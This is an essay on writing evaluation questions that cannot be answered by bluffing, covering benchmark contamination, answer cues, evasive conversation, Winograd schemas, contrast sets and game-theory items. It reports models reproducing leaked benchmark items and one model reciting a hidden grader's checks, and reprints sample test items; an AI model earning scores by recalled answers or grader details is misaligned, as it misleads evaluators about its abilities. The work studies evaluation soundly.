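# Designing Evaluation Questions That Cannot Be Answered by Bluffing

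## How a question gets answered without understanding

An evaluation question is meant to find out what a person or an AI system understands. Schools, licensing boards and companies that build AI models all use such questions, and AI researchers call a standard set of them a benchmark. Everyone who uses these questions infers understanding from a right answer, and that inference is often wrong.

MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects, is one of the best-known benchmarks. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov et al., 2026) reprints a question from its section on logical fallacies, which asks the test-taker to complete the sentence "Arguing that a lack of evidence proves something is the fallacy of". The correct ending is "appeal to ignorance", and the other options are "double negative", "equivocation" and "burden of proof". Someone who understands this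 fallacy can spot it in an argument such as "Nobody has shown that the well water is dirty, so it must be clean."

But a test-taker can get the mark without that skill. A student may have memorised the definition from a glossary, and a model may have met this question in its training text. Someone who has never studied logic may notice that "lack of evidence" and "ignorance" both describe something missing, and match them up. If the examiner drops the options and asks for a paragraph on the fallacy, a fluent writer may well pass by saying that it mistakes the limits of our knowledge for facts about the world, which sounds right but commits the writer to almost nothing.

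An *item* is one test question with its correct answer and scoring rule. *Bluffing* means getting credit for an item without the understanding its writer wants to test, whether or not anyone intends to deceive. A model that recites a leaked answer is bluffing, and so is an honest student who guesses well from the wording. *Comprehension* means the ability to use a concept or piece of information correctly across the cases where it applies. Nwadike and colleagues use the word for something weaker, the learned association of words and facts, which is one way to bluff as defined here.

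Comprehension in this sense is a matter of behaviour, and no test of it settles whether a machine has a mind. Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern made the same distinction when they proposed a test in *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012). They claimed only that a machine that passes behaves in a way we would say shows thinking in people, and did not defend the stronger claim that the machine is really thinking.

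### Recall

*Contamination* is the presence of an item or its answer in a model's training data. It happens easily because benchmarks are posted on the public web, where developers collect training text. Outsiders used to have to infer contamination from indirect signs, but the newest evidence is much more direct. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested four base models, which are trained to continue text but not further trained as assistants. They gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models wrote out the next questions of the same test, in order, with the options and correct answers, none of which was in the prompt. One copied programming problem kept a misspelling from the original ("examble").

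Qin and colleagues counted an item as leaked only if a model reproduced the full question, its options and its answer. By that rule, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and 85% of OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval and none of OpenBookQA. When the researchers marked every leaked item wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first to last of the four models. The lower score is probably too low, since ERNIE might have solved some of the leaked questions without having seen them. The method can also miss leaks, because a model may have seen a test even if it recites none of it.

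A model can also recall the scoring rule. In one task from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark for AI agents, the model has to harmonise a melody in the style of Bach, and the instructions give no vocal ranges. When Qin and colleagues asked Kimi-K3.1-Pro to list its instructions, it listed all four vocal ranges that the hidden grading program checks.

Recall also does not have to be word for word. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) covers six models. Five could reproduce MMLU questions and options exactly or almost exactly, and these five were sensitive to changes in wording. The sixth, DeepSeek-R1, reproduced nothing exactly but could partly reconstruct a good deal, and rewording hardly changed its accuracy. The study attributes this to a more diffuse kind of memorisation that paraphrasing does not defeat. That may be right, but we would also expect stable accuracy under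 rewording from a model that understood the questions.

### Cues and the chance level

A *cue* is a feature of an item that lets someone predict the right answer without the understanding being tested. In multiple-choice items, it often lies in how the question relates to the options. The wrong options, or *distractors*, are only useful if they attract people who lack the understanding. Nwadike and colleagues give an example from the benchmark CommonsenseQA in which the distractors fail to do this. The question says that Sammy wants to go to where the people are and asks where he might go. The options are a race track, populated areas, the desert, an apartment and a roadblock. Someone can pick "populated areas" just by associating "populated" with "people".

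A model may not use a shortcut even when one would work. To find out whether it does, an experimenter has to make the question meaningless and check whether the score drops. Ananya's *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests* describes one such experiment from 2021, in which Yanai Elazar and colleagues turned two-option questions into nonsense. The language model RoBERTa still picked the official answer at least 60% of the time.

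The *chance level* is the score a test-taker can expect from guessing alone, which is 50% with two options and 25% with four. It is easy to underestimate. *Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap* (2026) examines Vietnamese exams with questions in which the candidate marks each of four statements true or false. A candidate who gave the same string of four answers to every such question, without reading any of them, would have beaten independent guessing on 18 of the exams, because the answer keys did not contain equal numbers of true and false answers.

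### The fluent reply

Students knew about this route long before language models existed. The Harvard Crimson, the university's student newspaper, once published a guide to it. The guide's model sentence is that Hume "brought empiricism to its logical extreme". A student who never defines empiricism can write pages like this with almost no risk of contradicting himself, and without knowing anything Hume wrote.

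The best human example comes from *Examsmanship and the Liberal Arts* by Perry, who ran Harvard's study-counselling office. He describes a mathematics student, whom he calls Metzger, who sat an exam under a false name for a social science course he had never taken. The essay question offered a choice of two books. Metzger had read neither, and chose Geoffrey Gorer's *The American People* because the title gave him some idea of its contents. He guessed that Gorer was an anthropologist from an English-speaking country and wrote about the difficulty of observing a culture so close to one's own. The essay got an A-, with a note asking whether he could pin down his observations a bit more closely. His friend, who was taking the course, got a C+. Metzger got a D on the short factual questions, which Perry attributes to chance.

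Perry defends the A-. He defines "bull" as understanding what would make facts relevant without knowing the facts, and "cow" as knowing the facts without understanding why they matter. He thinks a university should value bull more. He has a point, since Metzger did understand something about observers and the cultures they observe. But the grader was wrong to take the essay as evidence that Metzger had read Gorer.

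Whether such an answer passes depends heavily on who grades it. In a single example from *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), a Thai bar-exam answer reached an acceptable conclusion but never cited the legal provision that decides the case. Three human examiners gave it 1, 7 and 8, while three AI judges all gave it middling marks between 5.5 and 6. In a Polish study, *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), the AI grader consistently overrated length and conventional style, and occasionally scored a fatally flawed legal judgment close to a pass. Giving the grader a model answer to compare with should help. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) cites earlier work in which AI judges without one tended to give wrong answers too much credit.

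### Evasion in open conversation

Bluffing is even easier in a conversation than in an essay. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game, now called the Turing Test, in which an interrogator converses by text and tries to tell a machine from a person. Levesque and colleagues accept Turing's emphasis on behaviour but object to the use of conversation, because people are very forgiving about what they accept as a contribution to one. ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, convinced some users that they were talking to a psychiatrist, largely by encouraging them to go on. In transcripts of the Loebner competition, a restricted Turing Test with a cash prize, Levesque and colleagues found puns, jokes, quotations and emotional outbursts instead of direct answers. An interrogator can respond to these only with more conversation,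 and the Loebner judges had five minutes. Even after a long exchange, two people reading the same transcript may reach different verdicts.

The program that won the first Loebner competition, in 1991, relied on evasion. Shieber (1994), a referee there, explains in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* that each contestant chose its own topic, and the winner's was "whimsical conversation". The program mostly repeated the judges' sentences with the pronouns swapped, often ungrammatically, and five of the ten judges classed it as human. Shieber points out that no reply could count against it, because even a senseless one fit the topic.

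Listeners also lose track of what the question was. In *The Artful Dodger*, Rogers and Norton showed people a mock political debate in which a speaker was asked about illegal drugs and answered about health care. Afterwards, only 39% could pick out the real question from four choices, compared with 88% when the question stayed on screen during the answer. In another experiment, viewers rated a speaker who smoothly answered the wrong question above one who answered the right question with pauses and "um"s. These viewers had nothing at stake, and an examiner should do better. Still, about three in ten viewers told in advance to watch for dodges missed the switch from drugs to health care.

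Modern models hardly need ELIZA's tricks to pass for human. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had interrogators chat for five minutes with two witnesses at once, a person and a machine. GPT-4.5, instructed to play a young, introverted character who used slang, passed for the human in 73% of its games. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of all games and probed knowledge or reasoning in only 12%, so the result is weak evidence about comprehension. Verdicts based on how directly a witness handled questions were among the most accurate, which fits the complaint of Levesque and colleagues.

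Conversation still has advantages. Jones and Bergen note that an interrogator can probe a weakness, while a benchmark is static and open to memorisation. *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (2026) describes oral exams in which each question builds on the student's last answer, and argues that a rehearsed script fails within one or two follow-ups. That is plausible if the examiner keeps pressing and has some rule for what counts as an answer. Lecture notes from the University of Rochester propose such a rule for the Turing Test, which would disqualify any contestant who persists in banter or in pursuing its own topics. The judges would have to decide when that had happened, so the disagreement over grading would return.

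### What a fixed question has to do

When a fixed question allows only two short answers, such as "the trophy" and "the suitcase", a joke or a change of subject scores nothing, and anyone with the answer key can mark the replies. Levesque and colleagues proposed a test made entirely of two-option questions for this reason. They recognised that the choice or order of words might still give the answer away, so they wrote the questions in pairs that differ in a word or two and have opposite answers. A fixed question is also easy to memorise once it has been published.

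A test-taker who lacks or misunderstands the one idea an item tests should therefore be unable to work out the right answer. The MMLU question on fallacies fails by this standard. A better attempt might present two people arguing about a well. Anna says that nobody has ever shown the water to be dirty, so it is clean. Ben says that a laboratory checked the water every week for a year, with a test that rarely misses contamination, and found nothing, so it is probably clean. The test-taker must say who commits the fallacy. Both argue from a lack of evidence, so the test-taker can't find the answer by matching the textbook phrase. They have to see that finding nothing is evidence of clean water only if the search would have been likely to find contamination. The draft still has a flaw, because Ben's argument is longer and contains the word "probably", and a test-taker could choose Anna simply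 because she sounds less careful.

A writer can use several methods to make a question harder to answer without understanding. Changing a single word can reverse the answer, and the writer can invent terms for the test, whose meanings nobody can recall. The writer can also make the problem more or less familiar, or ask the test-taker to apply a concept instead of defining it. Other methods are to check the item, for example by running it with its text removed, and to withhold credit until the test-taker gets several related items right.

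## Pairs of questions that differ in one word

The writer could keep rewording the draft question about the well until Anna's and Ben's arguments sounded alike, but could never be sure that no other clue remained.

A pair of questions deals with this better. Leave Anna out, and suppose that a laboratory tested the water once, with a method that rarely misses contamination, and found nothing. Ben concludes that the water is probably clean. Does the result give him a good reason? It does. Now replace "rarely" with "usually", and it doesn't. (The draft had a year of weekly tests, which would spoil the pair, because fifty poor tests that all find nothing can add up to quite good evidence.)

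Both versions mention the same laboratory, include the word "probably" and are the same length. Someone who answers yes because laboratories sound trustworthy will answer yes both times and be wrong once. The two versions form a *minimal pair*, which means they differ in one small, meaningful detail and have different correct answers. The term comes from linguistics, where it means two words, such as "pat" and "bat", that differ in a single sound.

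Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) explain the logic in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*. Any clue that doesn't depend on the changed word points to the same answer in both versions, so it must be wrong in one of them. A test-taker who always picks the most recently mentioned noun, for example, will be right exactly half the time. The question writer doesn't have to think of such clues in advance.

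### Building a Winograd schema

The best-known minimal pairs in AI are Winograd schemas, two-option questions that Levesque and colleagues proposed in place of the Turing Test. The name comes from Terry Winograd, who in 1972 gave the example of councillors refusing demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence. If "feared" is changed to "advocated", "they" refers to the demonstrators instead of the councillors.

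To build a schema, the writer starts with two parties of the same kind, such as two women, two groups or two objects, and adds a pronoun that could refer to either. If the parties were a man and a woman, "he" or "she" would give the answer away. The standard example uses a trophy and a suitcase: "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big." The writer then asks what is too big and offers the two parties as the only possible answers, in the order the sentence mentions them. Finally, the writer chooses a *special word* and an *alternate word*. Swapping one for the other must change the answer but leave a sensible sentence. Here the special word is "big", which makes the answer the trophy, and the alternate word is "small", which makes it the suitcase.

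The reader has to know that a thing fails to fit when it is too big or its container is too small, because the sentence doesn't explain this. The two words don't have to be opposites. In "Paul tried to call George, but he wasn't successful", "he" is Paul. Changing "successful" to "available" makes "he" refer to George.

In Levesque and colleagues' test, a program picks one half of each schema at random, and the test-taker sees only that half.

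Some schemas are too easy. In "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant", the alternate word is "carcinogenic". Only the women can be pregnant and only the pills can be carcinogenic, so the reader can ignore the rest of the sentence. A milder case is "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast", with "slow" as the alternate. A school bus can go fast, but people associate speed with racecars, which is a strong hint. Levesque and colleagues replace the racecar with a delivery truck. Randomly chosen names of people also work, since nothing connects "Joan" or "Susan" with the special word.

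In other schemas, the answer isn't obvious enough. If Frank was jealous when Bill said that he was the winner, the winner is clearly Bill. The alternate word has to make Frank the winner, and "pleased" doesn't, because Frank might be pleased that Bill won. In the repaired version, Frank feels either "vindicated" or "crushed" when his longtime rival Bill reveals that he was the winner. This works, though Levesque and colleagues worry that the vocabulary is now too rich for a test that a child should ideally be able to take.

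Writing schemas was slow. Kocijan and colleagues report that Ernest Davis, who wrote most of the original collection, managed about three an hour. One obstacle is that readers' habits in interpreting English pronouns can override common sense. If the writer puts Winograd's sentence in the passive, so that the demonstrators "were denied a permit by the city council because they feared violence", readers tend to think that the demonstrators were afraid. Other ideas fail because only one of the two versions works. Davis and his co-authors liked a sentence about Tom's books, which are full of mistakes, some of them quite "foolish" or "worthless". But "foolish mistake" is a much more common phrase than "foolish book", and they could not fix this problem.

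### Editing questions that already exist

Editing an existing question is often quicker than writing a new one. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, asked experts to make small changes to items from existing tests, usually reversing the correct answer. An original item and its edited versions form a *contrast set*. Most edits took one to three minutes, so a thousand would take roughly 17 to 50 hours.

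The edits depend on what the test is for. DROP is a reading test that involves counting, sorting and arithmetic. Many of its questions about wars ask which of two events happened first, and they usually mention the events in the same order as the passage. The editors therefore swapped the events in the question or the passage, or exchanged their dates. They also changed "shortest" to "longest" and added more reasoning steps. In NLVR2, where the test-taker judges whether a sentence is true of two photographs, the editors might change "twice the number of dogs" to "three times the number of dogs", or replace a photograph.

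Gardner and colleagues did this for ten tests and ran a strong model of the time on each. The table shows the model's score on the original test, its score on the edited items, and the percentage of contrast sets in which it got every item right, including the original. The first two columns use each test's usual measure, so those scores are not comparable across rows.

| Test | What the test-taker does | Original | Edited | Whole set right |
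|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLVR2 | Judges a sentence about two photographs | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| IMDb | Decides whether a film review is positive | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| MATRES | Puts two events in order | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 |
| UD English | Finds which word a phrase belongs to | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |
| PERSPECTRUM | Decides whether a statement supports a claim | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| DROP | Counts, sorts and calculates from a passage | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
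| Quoref | Works out whom or what a passage refers to | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 |
| ROPES | Applies a described effect to a new situation | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 |
| BoolQ | Answers yes or no from a passage | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| MC-TACO | Judges how long or how often things happen | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |

These models are long out of date, and their scores are useful now only as evidence about the tests. The largest fall, on DROP, was more than 25 points. Some of the edited DROP questions had extra steps, but the model did better on those (67.5) than on the questions where the editors had changed only the order of events (47.3). This suggests that the model had been relying on the order, and that the fall wasn't simply due to harder questions.

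The result for English grammar is even clearer. The last phrase belongs to "talks" in "They demanded talks with local US commanders", but to "demanded" in "They demanded talks with great urgency". The program got every version right in only 17.3% of the sets. Gardner and colleagues conclude that it had a fixed preference for one of the two words, and that what followed "with" almost never changed its choice. An ordinary test would probably have missed this, because a combination such as "demanded talks with" rarely appears twice in one.

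Editors can also make items confusing by accident, so Gardner and colleagues took four of the tests themselves, and nobody answered items they had written. Their scores fell by between 0.4 and 3 points on three tests, but by 6.8 on Quoref, from 95.2 to 88.4. They call the human scores comparable, but part of the model's 15-point fall on Quoref may well come from harder or unclear items.

### How the Winograd schemas fell

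Levesque and colleagues thought that a test-taker would have to work out what was going on to do better than guessing on their schemas. At first, the results seemed to support them. At the only Winograd competition, held in 2016, the best of six systems scored 58% in a qualifying round of 60 pronoun questions, which were meant to be about as hard as the schemas but did not come in pairs. According to Kocijan and colleagues, the best score on WSC273, the standard collection of 273 questions, then rose from 72.5% in May 2019 to 90.1% in November. In one study, people scored 92.1% on schemas from the same collection.

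The winning systems were language models first trained on huge amounts of ordinary text. Most then went through *fine-tuning*, which is further training on a particular kind of task, in this case pronoun questions much like those in the test. Nobody had built in any knowledge about trophies or town councils. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had predicted something like this in a 2011 email to Davis. He expected the challenge to lead clever engineers to find tricks for one narrow kind of sentence, without helping with the wider problem of understanding.

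Kocijan and colleagues, who include two of the three people who proposed the challenge, largely agree with him. They say it was a mistake to assume that a machine must use common sense to interpret these pronouns just because people do. In 2022, they also thought that models still had little common sense. Models have improved enormously since, but their point about the test doesn't depend on how much common sense models have. A high score on the schemas could come from more than one source, and nobody could tell which from the score alone.

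Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Back to Square One*. They gave the model that had scored about 90%, a version of RoBERTa, credit for a pair only when it answered both questions correctly. Its accuracy fell from 89.71% to 79.41% on the Winograd schemas, and from 71.49% to 58.45% on WinoGrande, a much larger collection in the same style written by paid online workers. Some fall is inevitable under this rule, because independent guessing gets a pair right a quarter of the time, compared with half the time for a single question. People would lose marks too. Someone who gets 92% of single questions right would get between 84% and 92% of pairs right, so the model was not as far behind people as its 79% may suggest.

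Combining the two scores shows that, on the Winograd schemas, the model got both halves right in 108 of 136 pairs and exactly one half right in the other 28. So in each of those 28 pairs it gave the same answer twice, as if the special word had not changed. Minimal pairs should expose this failure, but marking each half separately gave half credit for it.

In the experiment with nonsense sentences, Elazar and colleagues removed the trophy and the suitcase, leaving only "doesn't fit into because it is too large", but the model still had to choose between the two. It got both halves right in 40.35% of the Winograd pairs, far above the 25% expected from guessing. With only the last part of the sentence ("because it is too large"), it got 33.88%. The WinoGrande results were closer to chance, at 31.05% and 22.34%. The model got both halves of the trophy pair right from these fragments, although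 a fragment gives no basis for choosing. Elazar and colleagues suspect, plausibly, that it had memorised this famous example, since text from the web contains many of the schemas.

They also tested the models without fine-tuning. They put the correct noun in place of the pronoun, hid the special word, and had the model choose between "large" and "small". On WinoGrande, every model got fewer than 25% of pairs right, which is worse than random guessing, although Elazar and colleagues describe it as random performance. BERT-base, for example, got 53.12% of single questions right but only 11.11% of pairs, so it must have chosen the same word both times in about 84% of pairs. It probably favoured one word, largely regardless of which object the sentence was about. On the Winograd schemas, two of the six models did much better, and the best got 57.61% of pairs right. Elazar and colleagues put less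 weight on this result because the Winograd schemas contain more cues.

WinoGrande has a different problem, which is that many of its questions have lost their twin. Its creators used a program to remove questions that simple classifiers could answer, and the program often removed one half of a pair and kept the other. Kocijan and colleagues found that 56% of the remaining questions had no twin. Those questions have no protection against cues that nobody has noticed. RoBERTa's scores are consistent with this. The model got 78.3% on all the questions in the set that Elazar and colleagues used, but almost seven points less on those that still had a twin. Some items are also badly written. In one, a waiter can't cover round tables with square tablecloths, and the test-taker has to say which of the two were square, so the answer is already in the question.

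### Rewording the question, and newer pairs

A minimal pair checks whether a model's answer changes when it should, but it is also useful to check whether the answer stays the same when only the wording changes. In *WinoWhat*, Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025) rewrote WinoGrande questions so that the missing noun came at the end of the sentence. All ten models in their main comparison did worse on the rewritten questions. The score of LLaMA 2 70B, the best model on the original wording, fell from 78% to 70%. On a sample of 100 Winograd schemas, its score fell from 88% to 66%, and that of the smallest model in its family fell from 86% to 54%, hardly better than guessing.

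Memorisation is a plausible cause of the drop in scores, especially for the Winograd schemas, 58% of which appear in one large public collection of training text, but it can't fully explain the drop. Gevers and colleagues searched the training data of an older LLaMA model and found only 22 of the 1,267 WinoGrande questions, and the model did not do significantly better on those. They found none in the training data of another model, Pythia, yet the score of its largest version still fell from 63% to 52%.

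The scoring method changed along with the wording. For the original questions, Gevers and colleagues put each noun in the gap and compared the probability the model gave to the rest of the sentence. In the new versions nothing follows the gap, so they compared the probabilities of the nouns themselves. They think the new method is the better measure, and it may be, but some of the fall could come from the change in method, and we can't tell how much. The models are also old. The study is a good reason to reword questions, but not a good estimate of how much rewording would lower a current model's score.

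Linguists who study language models often use another kind of minimal pair. They give a model two nearly identical sentences, usually one grammatical and one not, and check which one it assigns a higher probability (Katz, 2026). In *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains*, Katz extends the method to rating scales by measuring the probability the model assigns to each number from 1 to 5, which also indicates how uncertain the model is. But this version uses only one item with several possible completions, so a model can still succeed by using a cue in the item. To rule that out, the tester needs a second item with the opposite answer.

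*CxMP* (Oba and Sugawara, 2026) is a benchmark about meaning that comes from the form of a sentence. From "He can't help Lisa, let alone Emma", a reader understands that Emma is harder to help, though no single word means this. The model has to prefer the statement that helping Emma is more difficult over the statement that helping Lisa is more difficult. The benchmark covers nine such patterns, and most have a second version with the names swapped.

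The swaps exposed many failures. In one of Oba and Sugawara's examples, "Gianna left Nancy with a receipt", a model correctly prefers Gianna as the one who provided the receipt. When the names are swapped, it still prefers Gianna, which is now wrong. Oba and Sugawara also vary the question. A model that answers "Gianna" when asked who provided the receipt may answer "Gianna" again when asked who received it, perhaps because it always picks the first name. They followed two models through training and found that the difference between results on the swapped and unswapped versions was small at first, then grew, then shrank again. The models seem to have started by guessing, then used shortcuts, and gradually relied on them less.

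Small models scored near chance on CxMP, and open models with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) still failed on some patterns. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025 and has since replaced with stronger models, got most patterns right. Its score may be slightly too high, because Oba and Sugawara also used GPT-5 to write the test sentences and screen out unsuitable ones. They did check a sample of the items with people, whose majority answer was correct for 96.65% of them. But for sentences like "She kicked at the ball", where the test-taker has to say whether it is clear that she hit it, the majority agreed with the official answer only 68% of the time. The Frank and Bill question had the same problem, and a model shouldn't lose marks for such items.

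Oba and Sugawara also replaced the ordinary words in four of the patterns with invented ones. The scores of Llama 3.1 70B dropped sharply, though they stayed slightly above chance, so much of its success with the normal sentences seems to have depended on familiar words. But Oba and Sugawara admit that invented words can also make a sentence unnatural, so the lower scores may understate the model's ability.

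### Where pairs go wrong

A pair protects only against cues that both halves share, and the word that changes can itself be a cue. Kocijan and colleagues discuss a schema in which a tree crashes through a roof in a storm, and the owner has to get "it" either repaired or removed. People repair roofs and remove fallen trees, so a test-taker can get both halves right by association alone, and paired scoring won't detect this. An earlier study found that 37 of the 273 Winograd questions had this flaw, although experts had written them with this danger in mind. Translation can add new cues. In French and Portuguese, the gender of a pronoun may reveal the answer, and the Portuguese translators had to drop eight sentences.

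The pair about the well has the same weakness. A method that "rarely misses contamination" sounds good and one that "usually misses" it sounds bad, so someone could answer correctly by matching good with yes and bad with no. The writer can make this harder by asking in another pair whether Ben still has reason to worry about the water, which reverses the answers. A version in which the reliable method does find contamination would catch anyone who just connects reliable tests with clean water.

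A pair can also make a system look worse than it is. Vamvas and Sennrich (2021) showed this in *On the Limits of Minimal Pairs in Contrastive Evaluation* with programs that translate English into German. They tested for errors that the programs hardly ever make, such as replacing a noun with *Ding*, the German for "thing". Each program scored a correct translation and one containing the error. One type of program, a small model trained to imitate a larger one, preferred the version with the error in about 5% of cases. For another very rare error, misuse of the genitive, the figure was about 9%. Anyone who saw only these results would think the program made such errors regularly.

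This happened because people had written the correct translations, in a style the program would never have produced. When Vamvas and Sennrich built the pairs from machine translations instead, the figures fell to about 1% and 0.4%. Real faults also became rarer but did not disappear. The share of cases in which the small model preferred a translation that dropped a negative prefix, turning "unexpectedly" into "expectedly", fell from about 22% to 6%. When a tester compares probabilities, as Gevers and colleagues do throughout and Oba and Sugawara do for every model but GPT-5, a wrong preference may therefore only mean that the sentences are unlike anything the model would write. The problem is much smaller when the model reads a question and answers it, because people also use it that way.

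Test-takers can also learn the format. Elazar and colleagues trained models on more and more WinoGrande questions and counted how many pairs they got right. Most improved slowly, but one, ALBERT, improved suddenly after only 500 examples. Elazar and colleagues think most of the common sense came from the training questions. For example, one WinoGrande question depends on steel being harder than wood, and a Winograd schema about a steel ball crashing through a table requires much the same fact. They also allow that ALBERT may already have had the knowledge and only needed to learn how to apply it. Both explanations are plausible, and we can't tell which is right from the score after that much practice. An examiner who wants to know what a model already understands should show it a few examples at most.

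Levesque and colleagues showed each test-taker only one half of a schema, but scoring pairs requires asking both halves. Someone who sees both together and knows how such tests work can infer the second answer from the first, so one lucky guess is enough to get the whole pair right. It is easy to ask a model the two questions in separate conversations. When testing people, the examiner can put the questions far apart or mix in pairs whose answers stay the same.

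Even a well-made pair shows a lack of understanding more reliably than it shows understanding. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that contrast sets have only "negative predictive power", since nobody can write every possible variation of a question. Kocijan and colleagues add that the whole Winograd collection leaves out large areas of common sense. It has only one schema about what people believe about other people's beliefs, and barely covers everyday crafts such as knitting. Someone who gets both halves of the trophy question right has used the special word correctly and probably knows something about objects and containers, but the pair doesn't test whether they can use that knowledge to pack a suitcase.

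## Questions that turn on one term or one given fact

The words that change in a Winograd schema are everyday ones such as "big" and "small", which few readers skip. Technical terms are easier to skip. A student who has half learned game theory may read "weakly dominated strategy", recognise "dominated" and ignore "weakly". In many exam questions this does no harm, because the answer would be the same if the question said "strictly".

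A term is *load-bearing* if replacing it changes the correct answer. To test a term, the writer replaces it with the one a half-informed person is most likely to confuse it with, then works out the answer again from the definitions. If the answer stays the same, the question doesn't test the difference between the two terms. Changing "weakly dominated" to "profitable" might also reverse an answer, but it is a poor test because hardly anyone confuses those two.

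### A worked example

Game theory is the study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. In the game below, one player picks a row and the other picks a column, and neither knows what the other will do. Each cell gives the row player's payoff first and the column player's second.

| | Column L | Column R |
|---|---|---|
| **Row T** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Row M** | 1, 1 | 2, 1 |
| **Row B** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

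The question is, "An analyst deletes weakly dominated strategies from this game, one at a time, until there are none left to delete. Can the order of deletion affect what remains?" The closest term to "weakly" is "strictly".

The lecture-note chapters *Strict Dominance* and *Weak Dominance and Never Best Responses* define the two terms. One strategy *strictly dominates* another if it gives a higher payoff against every choice the opponent could make. It *weakly dominates* the other if its payoff is at least as high against every choice and higher against at least one.

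With "strictly" in the question, the analyst can't delete any strategy. T gives 1 against L and B gives 2 against R, and no row gives more against either column. M ties for best against both, so no row is strictly dominated. The column player does better with L against T and with R against B, so neither column strictly dominates the other. The order of deletion therefore can't matter, and the answer is no.

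With "weakly", the analyst can start by deleting either T or B. Suppose the analyst deletes T first, which is allowed because M gives the same payoff as T against L and a higher one against R (2 instead of 0). The row player then has only M and B. Against M, the column player gets 1 from either column, but against B, the column player gets 0 from L and 1 from R. R now weakly dominates L, so the analyst deletes L. M and B both give the row player 2 against R, so the process stops, with payoffs of (2, 1).

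Now suppose the analyst deletes B first, because M gives the row player the same payoff as B against R and a higher one against L (1 instead of 0). With T and M left, the column player gets 1 from either column against M, but against T, L gives 1 and R gives 0. This time L weakly dominates R, so the analyst deletes R. T and M both give the row player 1 against L, so the process stops at (1, 1). The row player gets half as much as under the other order, so the answer is yes.

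The process can also end a third way. After deleting T, the analyst could delete B instead of L. That leaves only M, and since the column player gets 1 from either column, both (1, 1) and (2, 1) are still possible. The answer to the yes-or-no question doesn't change. But if the writer had asked for every possible result, an answer key listing only the first two endings would have been wrong.

The difference arises because a strategy can stop being weakly dominated when other strategies are deleted. M gives a higher payoff than B only when the column player picks L, so M no longer dominates B once L is deleted. In a finite game, this can't happen with strict dominance. A strategy that strictly dominates another gives a higher payoff in every column, so it still does after some columns are deleted. If the analyst deletes the dominating strategy itself, the strategy that dominated it also dominates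 the other one. *Strict Dominance* uses this to prove that every order of deletion gives the same result in a finite game.

### Why a load-bearing term is not enough

A test-taker can sometimes bluff even when the correct answer depends on a single term. Anyone who has taken a game theory course may remember that the order of elimination matters for weak dominance but not for strict dominance, and can then answer both versions of the question correctly without looking at the table. Someone who has never studied the subject might do equally well by guessing that a "weak" method is unreliable.

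A second game solves most of this problem. It comes from *Strict Dominance*, with the strategies renamed here.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 3, 0 | 2, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **Centre** | 2, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

Top strictly dominates Bottom, and Middle strictly dominates Right. Once Bottom and Right are gone, Top strictly dominates Centre, and then Middle strictly dominates Left. This leaves only Top and Middle, with payoffs of (2, 1). Under weak dominance, the analyst could also delete Centre or Left at the start. But Top never gives the row player a lower payoff than another row, and Middle never gives the column player a lower payoff than another column, so the analyst can't delete either, and every order of deletion ends with Top and Middle.

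In this game the answer is no with either term, so the game alone does not test the term. But the "weakly" version is useful alongside the first game, because someone who relies on the remembered sentence will wrongly say yes. To get all three questions right (the first game with each term and the second with "weakly"), a test-taker has to notice the term and check how it applies to the numbers. Someone guessing would get all three right one time in eight.

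The writer can also keep the term and ask something else about it. A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing theirs alone. In Matching Pennies, each player shows heads or tails, and one player wins if the coins match, the other if they don't. *Weak Dominance and Never Best Responses* adds a third option, Edge, and both players lose 1 whenever either picks it. If the players can't choose at random, the only equilibrium is for both to pick Edge. But heads weakly dominates Edge, since it sometimes wins and never does worse. If the analyst deletes Edge for both players, the remaining game has no equilibrium. Deleting strictly dominated strategies never removes an equilibrium, so the answer again depends on the word "weakly", and remembering the rule about order doesn't help the reader find it.

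Some terms are close in meaning to more than one other term. A strategy is *never a best response* if, whatever the opponent does, some other strategy gives a higher payoff. This is similar to being dominated, except that the better strategy may change with the opponent's choice. In another game from the same chapter, A yields 2 and 0 against the opponent's two choices, B yields 0 and 2, and C yields 1 and 1. Neither A nor B dominates C, yet C is never a best response. A question about which strategies the row player can rule out therefore has a different answer for each term.

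Working through the neighbours can also show that the question needs another word. If the writer drops the table and asks only whether the order of deleting strictly dominated strategies can affect the result, the expected answer is no. But *Strict Dominance* gives a counterexample in which each player names a natural number and receives that amount. Every number is strictly dominated by a larger one, so the analyst can delete them all at once and have nothing left, or delete all except 0 and stop. A strong test-taker who knows this example would correctly answer yes and lose a mark, so the question should say "finite games". *When Order matters for Iterated Strict Dominance* gives a more general condition under which order doesn't matter, which some infinite games also meet.

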